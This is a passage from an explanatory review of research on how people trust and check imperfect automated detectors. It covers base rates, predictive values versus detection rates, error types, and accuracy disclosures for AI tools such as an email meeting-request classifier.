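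Each trial lasted ten seconds. Participants used a joystick to keep a drifting circle on a crosshair, while the detector examined four photographs from the drones and announced "Danger" if it recognised a person. Participants could report a threat at once or switch to the photographs and look for themselves. They could see only one display at a time, and each switch took half a second, so checking the photographs made it harder to control the circle. Everyone did 50 trials with a less reliable detector and 50 with a more reliable one, and learned after each trial whether they had been right.

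### Five percentages from four counts

| | Threat present | No threat |
|---|---|---|
| Less reliable detector: alarm | 13 | 11 |
| Less reliable detector: silence | 2 | 24 |
| More reliable detector: alarm | 14 | 4 |
| More reliable detector: silence | 1 | 31 |

All five percentages for the less reliable detector come from its four counts:

Overall accuracy = (13 + 24) / 50 = 74%

Positive predictive value = 13 / (13 + 11) = 54%

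Negative predictive value = 24 / (24 + 2) = 92%

Hit rate = 13 / (13 + 2) = 87%

Correct rejection rate = 24 / (24 + 11) = 69%

The more reliable detector had an overall accuracy of 90%, predictive values of 78% and 97%, a hit rate of 93% and a correct rejection rate of 89%.

Du and colleagues expected predictive values to be the most useful and detection rates the least. An operator can apply a predictive value directly to an alarm or a silence. The hit rate gives the chance of an alarm when there is a threat, so the operator has to combine it with other information. Overall accuracy does not distinguish alarms from silences, but it at least gives a rough idea of how often to follow the detector.

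Predictive values alone do not reveal how many errors a system makes in total. Someone who knows only that 54% of alarms and 92% of silences are right can conclude that overall accuracy is between those two figures. To work it out exactly, they also need to know that the detector gave an alarm on 24 of the 50 trials, or 48%:

48% × 54% + 52% × 92% = 74%

A user who knows the two detection rates still needs the base rate to work out the overall accuracy. A user can therefore have accurate expectations about both alarms and silences and still misjudge the system's overall reliability.

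### From the hit rate to the chance that an alarm is right

To illustrate the problem, Du and colleagues describe an airport security officer whose automated aid checks luggage for threats. The aid gives an alarm for 95% of bags that contain a threat and stays silent for 95% of bags that do not. One bag in 100 contains a threat, so when the alarm sounds, the probability that the threat is real is about 16%.

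Bayes' rule gives the answer. Write P(alarm | threat) for the chance of an alarm when there is a threat, and P(threat | alarm) for the chance of a threat when there is an alarm. There are two ways to calculate the chance that a bag both contains a threat and sets off the alarm, and they must agree:

P(threat | alarm) × P(alarm) = P(alarm | threat) × P(threat)

Dividing both sides by P(alarm) gives the rule:

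P(threat | alarm) = P(alarm | threat) × P(threat) / P(alarm)

Alarms come from bags with threats and from bags without them, so their total frequency is:

P(alarm) = 95% × 1% + 5% × 99% = 5.9%

The chance that an alarm is real is therefore 0.95% / 5.9%, or about 16%. Harmless bags outnumber dangerous ones by 99 to 1, so mistakes on 5% of the harmless bags produce many more alarms than the dangerous bags do. When there is no alarm, the bag is harmless about 99.95% of the time.

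People find this calculation difficult because they may not know the base rate, or may know it but ignore it, which psychologists call base-rate neglect. They may also confuse the chance of an alarm given a threat with the chance of a threat given an alarm. An officer who made that mistake would expect 95 real threats in every 100 alarms instead of 16.

Makers can measure detection rates by testing a system on cases where they already know the answer. These rates should also stay the same when the system moves to a place where threats are rarer, provided the threats and the harmless cases are no harder to tell apart. Predictive values, like overall accuracy, change with the base rate. For the less reliable drone detector, they would change as follows:

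| Base rate | Alarms that are right | Silences that are right | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% (the experiment) | 54% | 92% | 74% |
| 5% | 13% | 99% | 69% |
| 1% | 3% | 99.8% | 69% |

A maker who printed "54% of alarms are right" on the box would badly mislead a buyer who rarely faced a threat. The maker could instead give the detection rates to the installer, who could combine them with the local base rate to calculate predictive values for operators. Du and colleagues note that physicians often receive only detection rates when a new medical test comes out, which leaves them to work out the predictive values themselves.

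### What participants did with each kind of figure

| | Overall accuracy | Predictive values | Detection rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Less reliable detector** | | | |
| Trust (0–100) | 53.15 | 53.21 | 58.82 |
| Compliance | 31.67% | 17.92% | 33.13% |
| Reliance | 46.54% | 83.85% | 37.69% |
| Correct detection decisions | 84.1% | 86.0% | 85.1% |
| Total score per trial (of 15) | 10.58 | 10.97 | 9.93 |
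| **More reliable detector** | | | |
| Trust (0–100) | 76.53 | 71.60 | 69.55 |
| Compliance | 58.33% | 47.78% | 54.72% |
| Reliance | 79.69% | 90.78% | 59.84% |
| Correct detection decisions | 89.8% | 91.3% | 90.4% |
| Total score per trial (of 15) | 12.15 | 12.22 | 11.38 |

The kind of figure people were given greatly affected how much they relied on the detector. With the less reliable detector, people who knew the predictive values left about five in six silences unchecked, compared with fewer than half in each of the other groups. With the more reliable detector, they still relied on silences significantly more than the group given detection rates, but not significantly more than the group given overall accuracy.

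The kind of figure had no significant effect on trust, compliance, or how quickly and accurately people detected threats. People given detection rates had lower total scores than either of the other groups because they were worse at keeping the circle on the crosshair. They switched to the photographs during more of the silences, and lost sight of the circle each time.

Predictive values raised reliance well above the level in the overall-accuracy group, but hardly raised total scores. This may be partly because the group with predictive values also checked more alarms. If participants checked whenever they did not follow the less reliable detector, those with predictive values made about 24 checks in 50 trials, 20 of them after alarms. Those with overall accuracy made about 30 checks, and those with detection rates about 32. Knowing that only 54% of alarms were right gave people a reason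 to check alarms, and those checks used up some of the time they saved during silences.

### Mistaking one percentage for another

People may have treated the detection rates as predictive values. The less reliable detector had a correct rejection rate of 69%. Someone who took this to mean that 69% of its silences were right would expect a threat during nearly a third of silences, when the true figure was one in 13. That person would check far too often, as this group did. The same mistake would make alarms seem 87% reliable instead of 54%. The group did comply with alarms more than people who knew the predictive values, but the difference was not significant.

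The overall-accuracy group's results also fit this account. People who applied 74% to silences would expect them to be right slightly more often than people who applied 69%, and much less often than people who knew the correct figure of 92%. Reliance in the three groups followed that order. The results for the more reliable detector fit less well. Its overall accuracy was 90% and its correct rejection rate 89%, so the groups given these figures should have relied on it almost equally, but average reliance was 80% in one group and 60% in the other. With only about 20 people in each group, chance could explain some of that gap.

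Before the main task, each participant had to correctly calculate the kind of figure assigned to them from an example, with help if they needed it, so they did not simply misunderstand the definitions. They may have understood what a correct rejection rate was but not what it implied when the system gave no alarm. Buyers who receive only a leaflet would probably find detection rates even harder to interpret.

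Du and colleagues report no data on what participants expected, so the confusion is only a possible explanation. Researchers could test it by asking people, before the first trial, how many of the next 100 silences they expect to be right. People who had confused the two percentages would answer with the correct-rejection rate.

### How often it pays to check

Du and colleagues treat the predictive values as the "gold standard" for behaviour. On this view, if 92% of silences are right, people should rely on 92% of them and check the other 8%. They conclude that the group given predictive values behaved most appropriately, because it relied on 84% and 91% of silences, which was closest to the 92% and 97% that were right.

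This standard would make sense if people could tell which silences were wrong, but participants had no way to tell while they were looking at the tracking display. The less reliable detector was silent 26 times and missed two threats. Someone who checked two of those silences at random would have an 85% chance of finding neither threat. The luggage example has the same weakness. Du and colleagues write that, leaving aside the consequences of missing a threat, the officer needs to check only 16 of every 100 bags that set off the alarm. Sixteen of those bags chosen at random would contain, on average, only two or three of the 16 threats.

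Someone trying to score as many points as possible, as in the warehouse experiment, should check only when not checking would lose more points on average than a check does. If all silences look alike and every check loses the same number of points, that person should check either every silence or none. The predictive value helps to decide which, but it is not the share of silences to leave unchecked.

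The scoring in the experiment makes it possible to estimate the best choice. Participants earned 5 points for correctly leaving a clear scene unreported and nothing for a wrong decision. For correctly reporting a threat, they earned 5 points minus half a point for each second they took. Suppose that a check takes 2.5 seconds to find a threat, which was about the average detection time with the less reliable detector, and that someone who reports without checking takes one second. A check would then raise the average detection score by these amounts:

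| | Less reliable detector | More reliable detector |
|---|---|---|
| Checking a silence | 0.3 points | 0.1 points |
| Checking an alarm instead of reporting at once | 1.9 points | 0.5 points |

In a pilot study, people lost an average of 3.7 tracking points per trial when they did both tasks together. A quick look at the photographs may have lost participants fewer points than that, but checking when the detector was silent was worthwhile only if it lost them less than 0.3 points. The best reliance rate was therefore almost certainly 100%, not 92% or 97%. The best response to alarms is less clear. If each check lost them one point, for example, they should have checked every alarm from the less reliable detector and none from the more reliable one.

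All the groups seem to have checked too much, since never checking would probably have beaten the average score in every group. Pilot participants scored 8.8 on tracking when they had nothing else to do. Someone who tracked that well and followed the detector without checking would have scored about 12.4 points per trial with the less reliable detector and 13.2 with the more reliable one. The best group averages were 10.97 and 12.22, respectively. The group given predictive values relied on the detector's silences most, so it came closest to the best policy for silences, even though matching reliance to the predictive value was the wrong target.

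Higher stakes would change this. Suppose operators lost 100 points for missing a threat and 3.7 points for each check. If they didn't check when the less reliable detector was silent, they would lose an average of 7.7 points each time, so they should always check. With the more reliable detector, they would lose an average of only 3.1 points, so they should not check. The best response would therefore differ between predictive values of 92% and 97%, even though both sound high.

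Checking only some silences can be sensible if a check interferes with the tracking task more at some times than at others. A participant might look at the photographs when the circle was steady and keep tracking when it was moving quickly. The best share of silences to check would then depend on how often the circle was steady.

A later experiment with a similar task gives evidence that people tend towards all or nothing. In *Adapting to Imperfect Automation*, Schuler and Yang followed 41 students over 100 trials with a detector whose alarms were right 70% of the time and whose silences were right 84% of the time. The students were not told any percentages. Between the first 25 trials and the last 25, average compliance rose from 29% to 54% and average reliance from 44% to 65%. As a group, the students seemed to be moving towards probability matching, in which people match their behaviour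 to the detector's performance.

An average near the predictive value can come from a mixture of people who nearly always follow the system and people who nearly always check it. In the last 25 trials, 20 of the 41 students left more than 90% of silences unchecked, six left fewer than 10% unchecked, and 15 were in between. After alarms, 31 students were at one extreme or the other, split almost equally.

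The same may have happened in the earlier experiment. If the three groups were equal in size, reliance on the less reliable detector had a standard deviation of about 41 points among people given detection rates. It would have been about 49 if each person had either always or never relied on the detector's silences, so many of them probably relied on the silences almost always or almost never.

Detection rates may also be worse than no figure at all. Schuler and Yang's uninformed students relied on silences about 57% of the time over the whole session. Du and colleagues' group with detection rates relied on the less reliable detector's silences only 38% of the time, although those silences were right more often (92% against 84%). This is weak evidence because the two experiments used different people and different mixtures of errors, and Du and colleagues had no uninformed group for a direct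 comparison.

### Combat identification

Most earlier studies compared people who had one kind of information with people who had none. The best-known test of predictive values is *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System* by Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009), which concerned a system meant to stop soldiers from shooting their own side. A device on the soldier's rifle sends a signal, and a transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet replies. If no reply comes, the system labels the person "unknown".

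In the simulated version, a "friendly" label was always right, but a person labelled "unknown" could be friendly, hostile or neutral. The participants therefore needed only the predictive value for "unknown", and half of them received it. Du and colleagues report that it had a positive effect on trust and reliance. The experiment supports giving this figure rather than no figure, but it did not test whether overall accuracy or detection rates would have worked as well.

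The chance that an "unknown" person is an enemy depends heavily on the proportion of friends to enemies on the battlefield. Suppose the transponder fails to reply for one friendly soldier in five. Among 50 friendly soldiers and 50 enemies, the system would label 10 friends and all 50 enemies "unknown", so 83% of the unknown people would be enemies. Among 90 friendly soldiers and 10 enemies, it would label 18 friends and all 10 enemies "unknown", so only 36% would be enemies. A soldier who had learned the 83% figure in training could fatally mistake a friend for an enemy in the second setting, even though the transponder's failure rate would be the same.

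Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson (2011) followed this work with *Beyond Identity*, which compared pie charts and random meshes as displays of the predictive values, each in an integrated and a separate version. Participants relied on the system more appropriately, and distinguished targets better, with the integrated and mesh displays. How well people use a percentage therefore depends on how it is displayed as well as on which percentage is given.

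Hollands later described related work on automated target detection for rifles to a journalist for Motherboard's *Can Soldiers Trust Guns That Tell Them Where to Shoot*. He said that participants who knew which way the detector was biased were more likely to identify targets in line with that bias. They also detected targets much better with the detector than without it, whichever way it was biased. That improvement came from having the detector, so it does not show that people who knew about the bias made better decisions than people who did not.

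Other systems put likelihood information into the alarm itself. A "warning" might mean that a target is very probable and a "caution" that it is less probable, so each level has its own predictive value. Du and colleagues report that people generally trust and follow the higher-likelihood alerts more. Graded alarms separate strong cases from weak ones instead of giving every alarm the same weight, as a single predictive value does.

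### Results that are less encouraging

In *Visualizing Probability of Detection to Aid Sonar Operator Performance* (Fletcher, Bartlett and colleagues, 2017), however, displaying probabilities did not seem to improve people's overall ability to distinguish targets from noise. Participants looked at simulated sonar returns and decided whether a target was present. As Du and colleagues describe it, the display included rings that indicated how likely a target was, given a return signal.

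Du and colleagues classify this as a study of predictive values, but its title leaves some doubt. "Probability of detection" normally means the chance that equipment will detect a target that is present, which is a hit rate. If the rings showed hit rates, the null result would fit the poor results for detection rates. If they showed predictive values, the study suggests that better information about uncertainty does not always help people tell signals from noise.

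Evidence about overall accuracy is also mixed. The previous section followed Du and colleagues in describing the experiment with four unmanned aircraft favourably, but Walliser, de Visser and Shaw (2016) emphasise a problem in *Application of a System-Wide Trust Strategy when Supervising Multiple Autonomous Agents*. When one aircraft was inaccurate and participants had performance information, they made less accurate decisions, spent more time checking images and rated the other aircraft as less trustworthy, although these were always right.

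These comparisons are probably with people whose aircraft were all accurate. If so, they measure the harm done by one inaccurate aircraft rather than by the information. *Evaluating factors that affect trust calibration* (Shaw, 2022) gives a fuller account of what appears to be the same experiment, which involved 161 students. For some of them, one aircraft was 70% accurate and the other three were perfect. Informed students were told the accuracy rates beforehand and also received feedback after every response, so the effect of the percentages cannot be separated from that of the feedback.

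Students who had this information matched their trust to each aircraft's accuracy better than students who did not. Uninformed students trusted all four aircraft about equally, even though only one made errors. But the informed students' better-matched trust did not improve their performance. Shaw concludes that even perfect knowledge of how a system performs may not stop people from judging its good parts by its bad ones.

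People given predictive values in the drone experiment seem to have treated the two figures separately, since they complied with only 18% of the less reliable detector's alarms but still relied on 84% of its silences. Earlier experiments, in which false alarms reduced reliance on silences, suggest that one figure might have affected how people responded to the other.

### Counts instead of percentages

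Makers could also present the same information as natural frequencies, which are counts of cases from a single sample. In the luggage example, 100 of 10,000 bags contain a threat, and 95 of these set off the alarm. Of the 9,900 harmless bags, 495 also set it off. That makes 590 alarms, of which 95, or 16%, are real. This is Bayes' rule again, but the reader only has to add and divide because the counts already include the base rate.

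The counts must come from the same sample for this to work. "The detector gives an alarm for 87 of every 100 threats and 31 of every 100 clear scenes" describes two separate groups of 100 and leaves out how common threats are, so these numbers are not natural frequencies, though they look like them. A reader who combined them would calculate that 87 of 118 alarms, or 74%, were right. The true figure for the less reliable drone detector was 54%.

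The statement "11 of 24 alarms were false" gives the positive predictive value in another form. It saves the reader no calculation compared with "54% of alarms are right", but it shows a careful reader that the figure is approximate, because it comes from only 24 alarms. A fuller statement would be more useful: "In 50 scenes like these, expect 24 alarms, 11 of them false, and 26 silences, 2 of them wrong." This lets a reader work out both predictive values, the number of errors in 50 scenes (13) and the number of scenes that contain a threat (15). Someone who remembered it could have accurate expectations about alarms, silences and overall reliability.

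Du and colleagues cite several studies in which people reasoned more accurately with natural frequencies than with probabilities, including Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995) and a later study of managers by Hoffrage and colleagues. But an operator tracking a moving circle also has to keep the information in mind and act on it within seconds, and may find two percentages easier to remember than four counts. Du and colleagues used only percentages and recommended comparing them with natural frequencies in future research.

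Such a comparison should give one group the two predictive values as percentages and another the full set of counts. Before the first trial, both groups should say how many alarms, silences and decisions overall they expect to be right. The comparison should also include a detector for rare events. If only one case in 10,000 is real, the counts must cover a million cases to show 100 real ones, and readers may find numbers that large no easier to understand than a percentage.

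## Telling users whether to expect false alarms, misses or both

Users who are told that a system gives false alarms, or that it misses events, have less to remember than if they were given two percentages or four counts. Unlike an overall percentage, this information also shows them which signals to doubt. They can then check the alarms if the system gives false alarms, or check for events when the system is silent if it misses them.

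The systems in the opening section face 100 events, 30 of them real, and make 10 errors. If a user has time to check 40 events and knows only that the system is correct 90% of the time, they might choose the events at random, and would find four of the 10 errors on average. A user who knows that all the errors are false alarms could check all 40 alarms and find all 10 errors. Knowing that all the errors are misses helps much less, because the user would have to choose 40 of the 80 events that raised no alarm, and would find about five errors.

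Knowing the error type helps users most when the state that might be wrong, alarm or silence, is uncommon. A smoke alarm that sometimes misses fires is silent nearly all the time, so users told to check during silences would have to check almost constantly. A warning that a system makes both kinds of error doesn't help users decide when to check, although it may stop them from assuming that either alarms or silences are always correct.

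### People who knew the error type in advance

Many experiments compare systems that make different types of errors but leave participants to discover the difference themselves. These experiments test how people react to errors. To test how an introduction to the system affects users, the experimenter has to tell them the error type beforehand.

Dixon and colleagues told participants which type of error to expect, but those who knew that their aid's errors would be false alarms still became less willing to rely on its silence, which was always right. Schuler (2024), in the University of Michigan dissertation *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, adds that this group did worse on a second task, tracking, than people who had no aid. The aid gave an alarm on 72 of 80 trials, so anyone checking its alarms would have been checking almost all the time.

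The experiment cannot show whether the announcement helped, because no group used the same faulty aid without knowing the error type. The other groups had an aid that missed events, a perfect aid or no aid. The experiment also measured behaviour, not how many errors people expected.

Wickens and Colcombe warned their student pilots to expect both false alarms and misses. The warning was equally true of both alerts they tested, although one gave more false alarms and fewer misses than the other. They compared the alerts with each other, so their results don't show what effect the warning had.

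### One detector, different errors

A label such as "prone to false alarms" can be right in one workplace and wrong in another. Schuler tested 125 students on Du and colleagues' drone-surveillance task. In all five groups, the detector gave an alarm for 80% of threats and 40% of clear scenes. Only the base rate of threats differed, from 10% to 50%. The table shows the results per 100 scenes for three of these base rates and adds a calculation for a base rate of 80%.

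| Base rate | False alarms | Misses | Alarms that are wrong | Silences that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 36 | 2 | 82% | 4% |
| 30% | 28 | 6 | 54% | 13% |
| 50% | 20 | 10 | 33% | 25% |
| 80% (calculated) | 8 | 16 | 11% | 57% |

When more than two-thirds of the scenes contain a threat, this detector produces more misses than false alarms. A maker who tested it mostly on scenes with threats might therefore warn buyers about misses, even though most buyers would mainly see false alarms.

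The number of errors of each kind is also a poor guide to how much to trust an alarm or a silence. At a base rate of 50%, the detector makes twice as many false alarms as misses, but a quarter of its silences are still wrong. A user told to expect mostly false alarms who then stopped checking silences would be making a serious mistake.

Nobody told the students what errors to expect, but they learned after each trial whether they had been right. Many gradually came to treat alarms and silences differently. In the group with a 10% base rate, compliance (the share of alarms on which students reported a threat without checking) fell from 26% in the first 25 trials to 6% in the last 25, while reliance on silences rose from 47% to 66%. In the group with a 50% base rate, compliance rose from 34% to 54% and reliance from 29% to 40%. An accurate introduction might have helped them learn this in fewer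 trials. Schuler recorded behaviour, trust and scores, but not what share of the alarms or silences students expected to be right.

The dissertation also includes a meta-analysis that combines results from 22 earlier studies in which people did at least two tasks at once. Compliance rose by about 7 points for every 10-point rise in the share of alarms that were correct, and reliance rose by about 9 points for every 10-point rise in the share of silences that were correct. People also checked less as either alarms or silences became more accurate. The accuracy of silences seemed to affect checking more than the accuracy of alarms did, but the difference was not quite significant (p = .08), and the checking data came from only three studies for alarms and two for silences.

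These results fit the idea that people check whichever state, alarm or silence, they have reason to doubt. But the analysis used the systems' actual performance, not what people had heard about it. It also compared compliance only with the accuracy of alarms and reliance only with the accuracy of silences, so it cannot rule out the spillover found in other experiments, in which errors in one state reduce use of the system in the other.

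### When users can check an alarm

In this research, "alarm validity information" means access to evidence about the particular alarm that has just sounded, such as a photograph or video feed, rather than a statement of how often alarms are right. Users with this access can find out whether an alarm is false, but may still not know how many false alarms to expect.

In *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014) tested in four experiments how being able to check alarms affects people's responses to them. According to Schuler, participants ran a simulated chemical plant in which between 10% and 90% of alarms were right, depending on the condition. When few alarms were right and participants could not check them, they ignored many. Participants who could check ignored far fewer, even when checking took more effort, but people began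 to ignore alarms again when their other work became more demanding.

If people respond to false alarms they have been told about as they do to ones they have experienced, a warning about false alarms could give operators who can check an alarm a reason to check it, and those who cannot a reason to ignore it. Even people who can check do not always do so. In the last quarter of Schuler's experiment, students whose alarms were right only 18% of the time dismissed 36% of them without looking at the photographs.

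Dismissing those alarms made sense under the scoring. Schuler applies a rule from his supervisor, Jessie Yang, under which a check on an alarm is worthwhile only if both of these are true:

Chance that the alarm is wrong × points lost by acting on a false alarm > points lost by checking

Chance that the alarm is right × points lost by ignoring a real threat > points lost by checking

In the experiment, participants lost 5 points for acting on a false alarm or ignoring a true one, and Schuler estimated that they lost 3.97 points by checking. Checking would have been the best choice only if an alarm were more than 79% likely to be false and also more than 79% likely to be true, which is impossible. The best policy was therefore to act on alarms that were more often right than wrong and ignore the rest, without checking any. The estimate of 3.97 is rough because it compares tracking scores on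 trials with and without a check, and people who checked often may have been worse at tracking anyway.

Higher stakes would change the answer, as they would for silences in Du and colleagues' experiment. Users who know the error type know that the alarms are the signals to doubt. Whether they should check, act on or ignore an alarm depends on how often alarms are wrong and on the consequences of each mistake.

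### Adding a figure for each state

Schuler compared percentages with counts, as Du and colleagues had recommended. In the experiment, 78 students did 100 trials of the drone task with a detector whose alarms were right 67% of the time and whose silences were right 75% of the time. One group received these predictive values as percentages, another received them as counts, and the third received no figures.

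| | No figures | Percentages | Frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance, first 25 trials | 33% | 30% | 27% |
| Compliance, last 25 trials | 55% | 57% | 55% |
| Reliance, first 25 trials | 28% | 29% | 48% |
| Reliance, last 25 trials | 42% | 51% | 54% |
| Total score, last 25 trials (of 375) | 276 | 280 | 284 |

The figures had no significant effect on compliance, reliance or total score. Schuler concludes that people who were given the figures adjusted slightly faster. The averages give some support to this, but the group without figures came from the earlier 125-person experiment, so the groups may have differed in more than the information they received.

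Giving people frequencies had the clearest apparent benefit. In the last 25 trials, 10 of the 26 people who received frequencies relied on at least 90% of silences, compared with five who received percentages and four who received no figures. Schuler reports a highly significant difference in how many people did this, but the published statistic matches a calculation that adds the counts from all four quarters of the session and so includes each person four times. A test on the last quarter alone gives a p-value of about .12, so the difference could be due to chance.

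This detector's alarms and silences were almost equally doubtful, so even someone who fully understood the figures had no strong reason to check one more than the other. Schuler's reanalysis of data from Du and colleagues includes their less reliable detector, whose silences were right far more often than its alarms (92% against 54%). Among the 20 people who knew these figures, 14 relied on at least 90% of silences in the second half of the session, and 11 checked at least 90% of alarms. Among the 20 who knew only the overall accuracy, the corresponding numbers were two and nine. Knowing the separate figures for alarms and silences seems to have mattered most where it let people stop checking one of them.

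Neither analysis includes what people expected before they began, and trust ratings would not fill that gap. In *Is Operators' Compliance with Alarm Systems a Product of Rational Consideration?*, Wiczorek and Manzey note that recent research had failed to confirm the role most theories give trust, which is that it is shaped by people's view of an alarm's reliability and then guides their response.

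### How many errors the user expects

A user who is told only the type of error may know which state to check but still expect too many errors there, because they haven't been told how often the errors happen. Someone who is told that a system gives false alarms but never misses may think of a neighbour's car alarm and expect half of the system's alarms to be false, when only one in ten is.

That user would check too much. Suppose that acting on a false alarm loses 20 points, checking loses 4, and ignoring a real event loses far more. Acting at once on every alarm would lose 2 points on average, so checking would double the loss. But someone who expects half the alarms to be false would expect to lose 10 points by acting at once, and would check every time. The statement would have led this user to a poor decision even though it directed them to the right state.

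Among these studies, only the Georgia Tech tractor experiment measured expectations directly. People who had heard definitions of both error types underestimated the alert's reliability by about 13 points, but they had also heard a general warning, so the result does not establish that the definitions caused the underestimate. Other users could overestimate reliability if they took "false alarms" to mean one or two a year.

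If a system makes only one kind of error, its maker can give users accurate expectations by adding one number to the error type. "One alarm in ten is false, and it never misses" tells users how far to trust the system both when the alarm sounds and when it is silent, as long as the base rate stays the same. If the system makes both kinds of error, the maker needs to give a figure for each.

### Errors with different causes

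Some researchers use "error type" to mean the cause of an error instead of its direction. Short (2026), in *Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use*, compared forecasts that failed because weather is hard to predict with forecasts that failed because an algorithm had miscalculated. In two experiments, 208 and 163 students advised a fictional school whether to close, which it was supposed to do if at least 6 inches of snow fell. Some students used a forecaster that was right 70% of the time, and the others used one that was right 90% of the time. Each student made ten decisions with only the forecast and ten with added symbols for temperature, humidity, air pressure and the storm's direction, which the study called "transparency".

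Nobody told the students how reliable the forecasters were, and the instructions Short describes did not explain why forecasts might fail. The students could learn the cause only from the symbols. In the first experiment, the symbols matched the forecast even when it was wrong, so they gave no sign of the error. In the second, they matched the actual snowfall, so a careful reader could in principle spot a bad forecast.

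Students with the more reliable forecaster trusted it more by the end, followed it more often and made more correct decisions in both experiments. The effects of the symbols were less consistent.

| Effect of showing the symbols | Experiment 1: symbols matched the forecast | Experiment 2: symbols matched the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Trust before each decision | Higher | Higher |
| Trust at the end | No significant change | Higher, mainly at 70% reliability |
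| Following the forecast | No significant change | Lower |
| Correct decisions | Fewer | No significant change |

In the second experiment, the symbols made people more willing to depart from the forecast but no better at choosing when to do so. The design of the symbols probably contributed. Two symbols pointing to heavy snow stood for 4 to 6 inches and three stood for 6 to 8, so the boundary between them was 6 inches, the school's decision threshold. The students did not know this code, and several said the symbols were confusing. Most still liked the symbols, and more than half in each experiment wrongly thought that the forecasts with symbols were more accurate.

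Short expected the symbols to produce more trust, less use and better decisions in the second experiment than in the first. Use (p = .33) and accuracy (p = .07) did not differ significantly, and trust at the end was lower in the second experiment. Short ran the experiments separately, with different students, so even a clear difference would have been hard to attribute to the cause of the errors.

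The forecasters with and without symbols also made different types of error. At 90% reliability, the forecaster without symbols made one false alarm, wrongly predicting enough snow to close the school, while the forecaster with symbols made one miss. At 70%, the forecaster without symbols made one false alarm and two misses, and the one with symbols made two false alarms and one miss. These differences could therefore explain some of the apparent effect of the symbols.

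Short asked students afterwards how many errors they remembered, but did not ask beforehand how many they expected. Those with the 70% reliable forecasters remembered an error rate of about 32% in both experiments, close to the true 30%. Those with the 90% reliable forecasters remembered 16% in one experiment and 18% in the other, when the true rate was 10%. These figures measure perceived reliability, and they may exaggerate the students' pessimism, because careless answers have much more room to be too high than too low when the true rate is only 10%.

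### The conditions that produce errors

The errors in Short's forecasts all occurred when the forecast was between 4 and 7 inches, close to the school's limit. Three of every ten forecasts were well away from the limit and always led to the right decision, so the 70% reliable forecasters were right on only four of the other seven. Students followed forecasts less often the closer the forecasts were to 6 inches, so they seem to have worked out for themselves where a small mistake would matter.

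An introduction can point out such conditions in advance. In *The Effect of Reliability Information and Risk on Appropriate Reliance*, Talone (2019) had people guard the edge of an area in virtual reality while a robot searched the area for target objects. The robot was 90% reliable in some environments and 10% reliable in others. Some participants received complete information about the robot's reliability and what affected it, and others received minimal information.

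People with complete information relied on the robot more when it performed well and less when it performed poorly. The consequences of the robot missing an object also differed between groups, but they did not affect how appropriately people relied on it. Talone's finding is about reliance, so it doesn't establish how many errors people expected in each environment.

An overall average would have been nearly useless for this robot. From a warning that it misses objects, participants would have known to doubt its reports of finding nothing. They still would not have known when to take over, because whether such a report deserves much doubt depends on the environment.

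The robot's performance varied far more between environments than most products' would, which made the information unusually valuable. An alarm that was 92% reliable in clear weather and 88% in fog would give users much less reason to change their behavior. The complete information covered both the robot's reliability and its causes, so the experiment does not show whether participants would have done as well if they had been told only the causes.

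Users can be told both which kind of error to expect and when to expect it. Suppose a collision alert gives false alarms in heavy rain and misses obstacles in fog. A driver who knows this can look before braking for an alarm in rain, and watch the road more closely in fog when the alert is silent. A driver who knows only that the alert makes both kinds of error has no reason to treat rain and fog differently. This information helps only if the driver can recognise the condition. If the errors came from a dirty sensor that the driver couldn't see, the alert would need to report the fault.

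## AI assistants: accuracy figures, sample errors and "can make mistakes" notices

Much like alarm makers, companies that make AI assistants can state an accuracy figure, show users sample errors, or print a notice that the assistant "can make mistakes". Chatbot companies have mostly chosen the notice. The most direct test of accuracy figures and sample errors, however, used an older and much simpler kind of AI.

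### An email tool that was right half the time

In *Will You Accept an Imperfect AI?*, Kocielnik, Amershi and Bennett (2019) tested a tool that looked for meeting requests in emails. It was a classifier, a program that sorted text into two categories, request and no request. When it found a request, it highlighted the sentence, and the user could click the highlight to add the meeting to a calendar with the time and date filled in. When it missed one, the user had to enter the details by hand.

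In a pretest, people expected the tool to be right about 75% of the time. The researchers wanted its performance to disappoint most users, so they fixed its accuracy at 50%. They then designed three ways to prepare people for it. An accuracy display showed a half-filled gauge, the figure 50% and a short caption. A set of examples showed the tool's verdicts on four sentences, from an obvious meeting request to a sentence that probably wasn't one. The tool rejected "Can we discuss in the morning?", which was arguably a mistake. A slider let users choose between fewer detections, with some requests missed, and more detections, with some false ones.

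The first experiment measured expectations. The researchers recruited 150 people online and kept the 116 who passed an attention check. Participants tried the tool on four emails and estimated how well it would work, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. They then saw one of six combinations of the designs and gave a second estimate.

| | Mean estimate before | Mean estimate after |
|---|---|---|
| Saw the accuracy display | 76.6% | 67.7% |
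| Did not see it | 73.8% | 79.2% |

The displayed figure lowered expectations, but people who had just read "50%" still expected 68%, an expectation error of about +18 points. On average, they moved their estimates only a third of the way to the stated figure. Barg-Walkow and Rogers' participants, by contrast, adopted almost exactly the figure they heard.

Several differences could explain this. Participants had already tried the email tool and committed to an estimate before they saw the figure. They may also have paid little attention to it, since people in the second experiment looked at the designs for only about 15 seconds on average. The caption described the figure as the percentage of correct meeting-request detections, which could mean the share of requests the tool finds or the share of its highlights that are right. With either reading, someone could reasonably assume the tool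 did better on emails without a request. The average may also combine people who accepted 50% with others who ignored it.

Everyone who did not see the accuracy display saw the worked examples, so the experiment compared a figure with examples rather than with no information. Expectations in the examples group rose by about 5 points, although the researchers did not test whether that change was significant. One of the four examples was an error, so a reader who took them as a fair sample would have expected 75% accuracy, which is close to what this group already believed. Sample errors that the maker picks to illustrate how a tool works can therefore mislead people about its error rate.

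The examples made people feel that they understood the tool better. Average agreement with statements about understanding its decisions and mistakes was 5.90 on a 7-point scale among people who saw the examples, compared with 5.44 among those who did not. The slider raised people's sense of control from 4.67 to 5.62. Neither rating measures whether people expected the right number of errors.

### Equal accuracy, opposite errors

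In the second experiment, 325 people (after exclusions) used the tool to deal with 20 emails. Some used a version whose errors were mostly false alarms (false positives), and others used one whose errors were mostly missed requests (false negatives). Both versions were right on 10 of the 20 emails.

| | Mostly false alarms | Mostly misses |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms | 8 | 2 |
| Misses | 2 | 8 |
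| Overall accuracy | 50% | 50% |
| Requests that the tool found | 5 of 7 (71%) | 5 of 13 (38%) |
| Highlights that were right | 5 of 13 (38%) | 5 of 7 (71%) |
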